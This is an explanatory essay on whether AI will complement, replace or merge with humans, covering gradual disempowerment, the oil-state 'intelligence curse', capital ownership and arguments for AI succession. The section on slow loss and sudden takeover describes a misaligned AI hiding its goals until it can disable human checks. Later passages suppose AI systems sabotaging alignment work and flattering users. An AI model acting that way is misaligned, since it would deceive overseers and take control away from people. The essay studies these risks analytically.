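# Will AI complement humans, replace them or merge with them? Three views of the long-run future and their risks

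## The three views and the terms they use

Writers on the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take one of three views. Humans and machines may continue to need each other (complementarity), machines may take over what humans do (replacement), or the two may become one kind of being (merger). These views are older than the electronic computer. They carry different risks: human extinction, humans' permanent loss of control over their affairs, or the collapse of a civilisation built on AI when its parts fail together.

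Each view describes a different future for a hospital's diagnostic service fifty years from now. Under complementarity, a radiologist and a program both read every scan. The program is fast and does not tire, while the radiologist notices when a patient is unlike the cases the program was trained on. The hospital finds more disease with both than with either alone. Under replacement, software reads the scans, orders the tests and chooses the treatment. The hospital employs no diagnosticians, because adding one would not improve the results. Under merger, there is still a doctor, but a device in her brain exchanges signals with an AI model, and neither she nor her patients can tell which part of a diagnosis came from her neurons.

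Complementarity means that humans and AI achieve more together than either does alone, because each supplies something the other lacks. Replacement means that AI does what humans did, so that human participation is no longer needed. It could leave the displaced people rich or destitute, and a person can predict it without approving of it. Succession is the view that replacement is acceptable or good, with AI minds as humanity's heirs. Merger could happen in several ways. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Whole brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In a looser merger, which needs no surgery, people and machines could come to depend on each other so deeply that they work as one system.

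### Three meanings of complementarity

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other. If F(H, A) is the output from H units of human work and A units of AI work, the two are complements when an extra unit of human work adds more output at higher levels of A (for a smooth function, ∂²F/∂H∂A > 0). For example, if output is H × A, an extra unit of human work adds 10 units of output when A is 10 and 20 when A is 20.

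In another sense, two judges complement each other by correcting each other's errors. How well this works depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each judge is wrong on a yes-or-no question with probability p, and the correlation is ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Two judges who each err 10% of the time are both wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when their errors are identical and the second judge can't correct any of the first's. Even at a correlation of 0, somebody has to work out who is right when the judges disagree.

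Biologists mean a stronger relation, mutual dependence, in which two populations need each other to survive. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gives the botanical example of the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect whose larva feeds only inside the fig.

Each of the three relations can exist in a hospital without the other two. When a technician operates the scanner and a program reads the images, more scans make the program more useful and a better program makes each scan more useful. But neither checks the other's work, and each could continue without the other. A radiologist and a program that read the same scans can correct each other's errors. If each alone finds 90% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, together they find 99%. Yet they are substitutes in production, because the first reader adds 90 percentage points and the second only 9, so the program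 makes the radiologist worth less to the hospital. In a hospital on an island cut off from outside help, software might control the power supply while a small crew replaces the software's failed hardware. The crew would die without the power, and the software would stop without the crew. But once the crew is large enough for the job, adding another technician doesn't make the software more productive, and nobody in the crew reviews the software's decisions.

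Showing that a claim is true in one of these meanings does not establish it in another, though people often argue as if it did. Evidence that doctors and software catch each other's mistakes is not evidence that doctors' wages will hold up, and high wages would not show that AI systems could never run without people.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, and in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he distinguished four ways it could happen. First, humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Second, it could survive but never reach maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not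 recover. Third, it could reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Fourth, it could reach maturity in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. A breakdown of AI-run infrastructure from which nobody could rebuild would be an example of the second. A lasting loss of human control fits best under the third, if what the machines then did with the world was bad.

That "if" matters because Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. On this account, people who altered themselves until they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens* would not have suffered a catastrophe by doing so, and permanently preventing such a change might itself be one. The definition alone therefore helps the case for merger. The philosopher Hilary Greaves applies similar reasoning to AI in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Greaves argues that,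 from an impartial point of view, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by machines need not be a catastrophe, provided the machines have what made humans special: intelligence and sentience, which for Greaves means a high capacity for well-being.

Two people can agree about every event in a future and still disagree about whether it included a catastrophe. Counting human extinction as a catastrophe, whoever comes afterwards, avoids settling the question by definition. Advocates of succession can still argue that the successors would make up for the loss, but they have to give reasons.

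Greaves also points out a difficulty that bears on any slow loss of control. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, people living just after a takeover could not be sure they had been through one, because the takeover might not be permanent. She prefers a definition in terms of expected value, under which an event can qualify by making that destruction likely.

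### Diversity and redundancy

Redundancy is spare capacity that lets one part of a system do a job when another fails. Diversity is difference in how the parts think or are built, which means they tend to fail at different times. Ten identical pumps in a hospital basement provide redundancy without diversity. If the hospital instead has two pumps of different makes and needs both to supply the building, it has diversity but no spare capacity.

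Spare copies can give less protection than they seem to. If each of the ten pumps fails on one day in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, all ten fail on the same day with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if the pumps share a faulty seal that stops them all on one day in ten thousand, the hospital should expect to lose its water about once in 27 years, and buying ten more of the same pump would not help. When one event disables several supposedly separate parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

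Copies of one AI model resemble the pumps, since they may share weights (the numbers that training produces), training infrastructure and computing hardware. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats the resulting common failures as the central hazard for a line of AI systems. It mentions that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Those agents provide a lot of redundancy but possibly very little diversity. A human who reads scans alongside many copies of one program adds diversity if her errors differ from theirs, but she adds redundancy only if she could run the service without them.

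### Where the ideas came from

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, set out much of the later debate in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch signed "Cellarius". He argued that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Lo and Zhao have since turned this remark into a formal model. Butler thought the dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves. He believed this was a long way off, though he noted that machines already helped to make other machines. Although he described human servitude as rather comfortable, he ended the letter by demanding that every machine be destroyed immediately.

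After the first computers were built, the satire's idea became a technical question. By 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing was writing that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) collected the passage with other early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that once this process took off, people would no longer need to work. He thought the machines' handling of the problem would determine whether utopia or extermination followed, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

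J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, made the case for partnership a year later. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but the record suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very rare situations that no program covered, while computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider distinguished this partnership from "mechanically extended man", in which machines only extend a person's reach or sharpen their sight, and from automated systems whose human operators do whatever engineers have failed to automate.

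The fig tree comparison implies a mutual dependence that this arrangement lacked. A scientist of 1960 who lost the computer would have worked more slowly but survived, so Licklider was describing complementarity in production, with some correction of errors. He also expected the arrangement to be temporary, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. Licklider added that the 15 years might be 10 or 500.

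Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which would bring about an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that it would be docile. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and replied that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also described another route to superhuman intelligence, intelligence amplification, in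 which people and computers become more and more closely linked. He thought this route was probably easier, since it starts from minds that already work.

By then the roboticist Hans Moravec had given succession its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988), in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. His forecasts also include merger. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he describes a future in which most people live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies, while some replace their bodies and brains part by part.

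The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the idea of merger, through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequels. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected that from about 2030 tiny robots in the brain would connect human thought with machine intelligence, and that the machine part would eventually dwarf the biological part. He and Moravec foresee rather similar worlds but classify them differently. Kurzweil would still call the machine intelligence human, since it comes from a human-machine civilisation and is based partly on the design of the brain. That test is too broad, because a robot economy with no living people could pass it through its ancestry, and few people who fear replacement would find that reassuring.

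### Forecasts, goals and warnings

Each view can be a forecast, a goal or a warning, and the same writer may offer more than one. Butler predicted the rule of machines, made it sound pleasant and called for war against it. Licklider recommended partnership but predicted that it would end. Someone who says that humans and AI "are complementary" may be describing hospitals today, predicting how hospitals will work in fifty years, or urging engineers to build tools that keep doctors useful. Measurements of how doctors perform with and without software are direct evidence about the description and less direct evidence about the prediction. They bear on the recommendation only when combined with a view about what is worth keeping.

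Koçak, Puranam and Truong measured some of this confusion in *Why They Disagree* (2026). They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. When they paired optimists' conclusions about existential risk with pessimists', 82% of the pairs were contradictory. On jobs the figure was 37%, so one person could consistently have held both conclusions in most pairs. Where speakers did contradict each other on these two topics, they differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. But they also left about 40% of their value judgements and definitions unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts. The sample is one podcast with many technical guests, and optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly agree that it would be bad. People don't agree in this way about succession, so unstated values and definitions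 probably explain more of the disagreement there.

Distinguishing these terms separates the disagreement between the views into questions that need different kinds of evidence. Would anyone still need human work if machines could do all of it? Do people and AI make mistakes in different cases, and can they tell whose answer to trust? If either people or AI failed, how long could the other continue? Would AI treat people better if it depended on them? Would minds that came after humans, or grew out of them, preserve what humans have reason to care about? Experiments and economic models can help with most of these questions, but the last also requires a judgement about what is valuable.

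## The case that replacement would cost humans control of their future

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it from them. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and later writing on the subject mostly starts from it. Gradual disempowerment is their term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles. They expect the loss to be worldwide and permanent. They also think it could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of the world's resources, and people would no longer decide where those resources went.

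### From lost work to lost influence

According to this argument, institutions treat people as well as they do partly because people have some deliberate control over them, through voting, choosing what to buy and quitting jobs they dislike. Institutions have also needed people to function. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a film studio needs writers and an audience. So even a leader who cared nothing for human welfare had a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

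AI could remove that reason by doing the same jobs better or more cheaply, without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that has replaced them, and a ministry that waits for officials to read every file will act more slowly than a rival state's ministry that uses AI. Each replacement can make sense, and people may welcome it, but each makes an institution a little less dependent on people. As that dependence weakens, so do the deliberate controls. For example, a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott does no harm if the boycotters had no money to spend.

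Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one part of society speed up losses in the others. If AI companies earn most of a country's income, they can pay for lobbying that produces laws favourable to automation, which raise their share of income further. If AI systems also write most of what people read and watch, voters may come to see human decision-making as an outdated expense. Until now, competition has also limited how culture could change, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work tended to die out or lose to its neighbours. Once machines do the work, such a culture could spread without putting its society at a disadvantage. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument but accepts this point.

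*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole spiral starts in culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern markets and states. It cites as evidence that recommendation algorithms on social media have already made politics more radical and weakened trust in institutions. Even if this is right, these effects are much less severe than a culture that no longer serves human interests at all.

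*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who are still alive. They must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. People can therefore rely on machines without losing control to them. A country that lets software assess its taxes meets neither condition if its parliament can still change the rules and hire human assessors. It might meet both, even with a large and rich population, if nobody understood the rules any longer and every attempt to change them failed.

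### A government that does not need its people

The argument is easiest to follow in the case of the state. Suppose a government lives mainly on taxes on wages, and a year of schooling costs it $10,000 per pupil and raises each pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $15,000, so it has a financial reason to fund the schooling even if it doesn't care about children. Now suppose machines do nearly all paid work, and the same year of schooling adds only $5,000 to a pupil's earnings. The government gets back $1,500. It may still fund the schooling, but only because somebody in power wants to or has to.

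The government would then get much of its revenue from taxing a handful of AI companies, which would give ministers a strong financial interest in providing what those companies need, such as land, electricity and chips. Ministers would also have to worry that funding a generous welfare payment from those taxes would leave the country behind a rival that spent the money on more computing power.

Citizens would still have the vote, but rulers respect election results partly because ignoring them is dangerous: officials may stop working, crowds may fill the streets, and soldiers may refuse to fire on the crowds. Automated police would refuse only if someone had designed them to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how armies could lose the same safeguard without any plan to oppress anyone. Commanders compare human operators with AI systems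 that are faster and perhaps cheaper, and turning down the better weapon looks irresponsible. As AI systems replace the operators, the army also loses the people who could disobey an order.

Weapons have shifted power between rulers and ruled before. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine retell an example from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced chariots, power spread, and economic inequality fell. A drone force under central command would tend to concentrate power again, as bronze did.

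At this point, ordinary citizens have lost their hold on the government, but the president, generals and company owners who still command the drones may have more power than ever. Kulveit and colleagues must also show that these people would lose control, and most objections to their argument concern that step.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine call the state's changed incentives the "intelligence curse". In their account, powerful organisations lose their reason to invest in people once they can use AI instead. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that can raise its money from oil or minerals has less reason to develop a population worth taxing. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet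 an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that other resource-rich countries have done far better. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments stop caring about their citizens, names Oman among the countries where oil has left most people in abject poverty, but Oman's record better supports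 the opposite conclusion.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as in Oman, bought off the population with public services. Automated surveillance and policing would weaken that threat. Drago and Laine therefore expect that autocracies with labour-replacing AI would have little reason to follow Oman's example, and that a ruler who did so under pressure could later return to repression.

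Norway avoided the curse in a different way. It had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is only limited comfort for rich democracies, because nobody has yet observed a democracy whose government could do without its people. Even Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its people still do the country's work, pay much of its taxes and staff its army.

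Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of state revenue for signs of the curse. The warning would be a large rise, driven by AI companies, in the share that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This is a poor gauge by itself, because very different countries can have similar revenue sources. Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil. A rising share would show that a government depended less on its people for money, but not how it would respond.

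AI also differs from oil in that it does not run out. A sensible oil state prepares for the day when it will need productive citizens again, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do, but a state that relied on AI would not have that reason to prepare. Oil also needs people to pump it, ship it and manage the proceeds, whereas sufficiently good AI and robots could take over those jobs too. Both differences make the AI case worse. On the other hand, AI could produce far more wealth than oil ever has, which would make it cheap to look after everyone. A government might then do so out of habit, decency or a mild preference that its citizens not starve. How likely this seems depends on how closely one thinks institutions follow their incentives. The record of oil states suggests that they follow them loosely, with some very large exceptions.

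### Slow loss and sudden takeover

The older fear about AI, which Good and Vinge discussed, is that machines will take control quickly. In the usual version, an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It hides this until it is strong enough to win, then disables whatever could stop it. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a hidden plan or a decisive moment, through steps that are all legal, public and popular.

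The two dangers also call for different remedies. If engineers could make every AI system do what its developer wants, they would remove most of the risk of a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to stop the slow loss of control, because a system that serves a company will help it compete, including by replacing its staff. For this reason the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats slow loss as a threat even in worlds that would have survived faster threats, and says he knows of no good solution.

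Replacement makes a sudden takeover easier. Hostile software would have to deceive or coerce hundreds of staff in a hospital where people still order the tests and switch on the machines, but it would only have to stop obeying in a hospital without staff. The same is true of power stations and armies, and people who had not done the work for twenty years might be unable to take it back. Replacement also increases the risk of losing control gradually, because it removes the everyday need for people that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, has kept institutions roughly aligned with human interests. A gradual handover could also end in a sudden takeover, if a society hands over its institutions one by one to systems that behave well and some of them do so only until they can take control.

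### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the slow scenarios implausible as they stand because almost nobody in them fights back. Jedlička is criticising Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption pile up until society collapses. According to Jedlička, both accounts include only positive feedback, which reinforces a trend. For example, automation weakens workers, who then cannot resist more automation. Negative feedback would slow the trend, as when automation angers workers and they organise and vote for limits. A model with only positive feedback will end in disaster whatever the world is like.

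Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. A uniform worldwide loss of human control also looks unlikely because countries start from such different positions. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI law, China's Communist Party can slow or redirect deployment, and the United States has mostly left companies alone. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the possibility that people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they change its course before it arrives.

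These examples suggest that people will probably resist replacement, but they are weaker evidence that resistance will succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers' strike worked because studios needed writers, and a studio that could make films without them would have had no reason to negotiate. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people, and may achieve little if it comes late. Differences between countries could help by preserving alternatives. But if heavily automated states become richer and better armed, the others will face pressure to copy them, which is how McInnes and colleagues think competition between states has worked in the past.

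Jedlička's own conclusion is more modest than the criticism may suggest. Society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt, and a failed revolt could entrench the order it was meant to overthrow. People might still lose control permanently. The critique therefore gives a good reason to doubt that the loss of control would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would happen.

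*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attempts to supply the missing mechanism. It describes governments that let AI systems allocate resources to whatever problems attract the most attention. Officials then come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and cut it. Once they have cut enough, citizens can no longer contest any decision, including the cuts themselves. The early steps are easy to imagine, since governments already trim consultation to save time. The final step needs more support, because legislatures have restored procedures they once abolished. The loss would be irreversible only if something stopped them from doing so again, and automated force or deep dependence on the AI systems seems more likely to do that than short-sightedness.

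### Could ownership take the place of work?

Many people have influence without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them, and a shareholder can live for decades on dividends. If machines did all the work, perhaps everybody could live like this. Davidson argues that when people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Unless the law lets AI systems own property, they earn nothing for themselves. Even if they did earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down until they barely covered running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left.

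Ownership protects humanity as a whole if no wealth leaves human control, or if the wealth that leaves grows no faster than the rest. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow by 5% a year, while AI systems control the other 1% on their own account and their holdings grow by 10% a year. The two holdings would be equal after about 99 years. If AI systems instead start with nothing and can never acquire anything, the human share stays at 100% however productive the machines become.

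Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital early has not reliably kept people in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. They were well placed to make the huge investments industry needed, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without any violence. Factories, railways and supply chains earned much higher and more variable returns than farmland, and industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. AI may likewise create forms of capital that today's owners do not hold.

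However, the aristocrats lost to other people rather than to the tools used on their land, and they chose their own investments. Davidson expects future owners to have AI managers that would move their money into the new assets, and he notes that an owner could keep up with any competitor by letting the AI earn as much as possible without checking in. That answers Millidge's point about returns, but the owner gives up some control. Owners who never check on the AI have influence only if it continues to act in their interest and they can still spend the proceeds.

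People can also keep legal title after they lose real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say over what it collects or where the money goes. But it took force to separate the title from the power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and a later revolt drove out James II, so the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

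For most people, the more pressing problem is that they own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that labour is naturally spread across the population, because each person has one brain and cannot accumulate more, whereas a few people own much of the capital and even fewer own AI services. Davidson agrees that power would probably become extremely concentrated in a small group without any of them staging a coup, but he disputes the claim that this group would lose power too. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how permanent it was and how the owners behaved. In Bostrom's terms, it could easily be a mature civilisation in a dismal form.

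Several proposals would spread ownership before wages disappear. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake in productive assets, and social funds that would hold such assets on the public's behalf. These would solve the problem of distribution, but everyone would then depend on the state to honour the arrangement. Citizens who lost their payments in an automated economy could not go back to work, as someone who loses their savings can today, and they would have no labour to withhold in protest. Pensioners already depend on similar payments, but their example offers limited reassurance because they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to be old themselves one day.

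*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal responsibility of AI agents, replies that political dangers call for political protection, and that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These formal rights matter, especially where courts and legislatures are strong. But they don't settle the matter, because the worry is that a government that no longer needed its citizens might ignore their rights.

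### Could AI represent the people it replaced?

People who cannot follow an automated government on their own might be able to with help. Davidson suggests that everybody could have an AI system that looks after their political interests, reads every bill and warns them when an institution is turning against them. Presidents and company heads would also want truthful AI advisers, and would have them. Since only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, they should be able to agree on limits before they all lose control. A slow process would also leave time to study the problem and use AI to fix it. His rough guess is that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

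Defenders of the gradual argument ask whom the government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they neither made nor understood. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. They also imagine two competing organisations run by people with AI help. One tells its AI to make the organisation as powerful as possible, while the other adds the condition that its human leaders stay in charge. They expect the first to win, but its leaders to have lost control by then.

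That outcome depends on how much the condition disadvantages those who keep it, and on whether they are wiped out or merely grow less. A firm that keeps human directors might survive comfortably with a smaller market share, but an army that waits for human approval might not survive a war. The contest therefore describes rival states more convincingly than rival companies, though even states can sign treaties. Leaders also have a selfish reason to insist on the condition, because they want to keep their own power.

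Davidson tried to build the best version of the opposing case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies develop leading AI models and hundreds more adapt them for sale. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't entirely truthful or loyal either. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so suppliers of franker ones lose customers. Ideologies emerge to justify handing over more control, and those who object deploy less AI and fall behind. Davidson doubts that this could last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. They would probably either improve it or deliberately sabotage it, and sabotage would turn the slow problem into the familiar sudden one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for decades.

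Researchers have begun to model what relying on an AI adviser does to one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that can be written, with its notation slightly simplified, as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without an adviser. E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to achieve those same goals at time t, after the adviser has become part of their life. If a person could have scored 60 alone and now expects 45, the index is 15. In the model, this loss can occur even though the person's goals have not changed, because as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring its messages and acting independently. A benevolent adviser offsets some of the loss. The model covers one person rather than a society, and it leaves out any change in the person's goals, which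 is the focus of arguments about culture.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It counted conversations that risked leaving users with a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that were not their own, or actions at odds with what they cared about. Following an AI's advice was not enough to count. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more often on personal subjects such as relationships. With more than a billion people using AI, even that rate can affect a great many of them, but it is not evidence that humans are losing control of institutions. Connecting the study to that larger argument requires a forecast that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those teams outperform unaided people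 while producing work that reflects human values less and less, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values even while humans are still involved in the work.

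## The case for welcoming AI successors

Some people who expect machines to take over from humans would welcome them as heirs, because they think the machines' future could be as good as a human one or much better. *Alignment and succession*, an essay opposing this view, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with naming it "successionism" and separates two versions. In the first, AI systems steer the world by their own judgement and humans live on in it. In the second, no humans remain, and machines are the only beings whose lives can go well or badly. A person can want the first without the second, but successionists don't always make clear which they mean.

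### Heirs, offspring and torches

Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" compares intelligent machines to children, who help their parents for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes while the parents grow old and die. Moravec expected machines to do the same and thought little need be lost, because they could remember almost everything about the people who made them. The comparison makes the end of humanity look like a death at the end of a good life, but it doesn't show that people should make way for machines, because parents die whether or not they have children, and humanity has no fixed lifespan.

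Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), sees succession as a stage in the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing intelligent machines. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that people can choose to be horrified by these machines or to take pride in them as offspring. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting them with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

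Most of what the public knows about the views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, comes from Elon Musk. Musk testified in April 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to the testimony quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species merely because he belongs to it. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose.

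Musk's position has become less clear. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital intelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition" for such a bootloader. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) treats this as a conversion to successionism. Two months later he said he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

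The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings, and that this process produced life. Verdon thinks that intelligence carries the process further and that people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" (quoted in Sigal Samuel, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Vox, 2026).

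Samuel also describes a symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella wants to see a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences that people cannot imagine, he saw no good reason to insist that humans keep carrying it.

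### If experience is what matters

The moral argument for succession in Faggella's image is that joy is good and suffering is bad because of how they feel, and perhaps a mind does not need living cells to feel them. If machines could have richer lives than people, and many more of them, then a future full of machines could contain more of what matters. Most people already accept part of this reasoning. Adoptive parents love children who don't share their genes, and campaigners for racial equality and animal welfare succeeded by persuading others to look past differences that had once seemed decisive. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton draws the practical conclusion that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

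The argument fails if the machines feel nothing. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. That falls short of Faggella's own standard, because preserving human text, as a library does, benefits nobody if no conscious being is left to read it. Asking the machines wouldn't settle whether they feel anything, since they learned to talk about feelings from human text and might describe them fluently whether or not they had any. Scientists also have no agreed test for consciousness.

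Conscious successors might also care about worthless things. *Alignment and succession* raises this problem for people who say that complexity is what ultimately matters. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. Random noise scores highest, because no program can describe it more briefly than by listing it. Faggella says successors should expand "potentia", a term of his own. A commenter on the essay defends him by saying that he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, not proposing a quantity to maximise. That avoids the problem with noise, but it gives developers no way to check whether a particular AI is worthy.

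Even a convinced successionist has a reason to delay the handover. If machines could flourish for a billion years, waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of that flourishing, while handing over to machines that felt nothing would lose all of it. But humanity might die out during the wait and leave no successor. If the risk of extinction is one in ten thousand a year, it adds up to about 10% over a thousand years, but only about 1% over a century.

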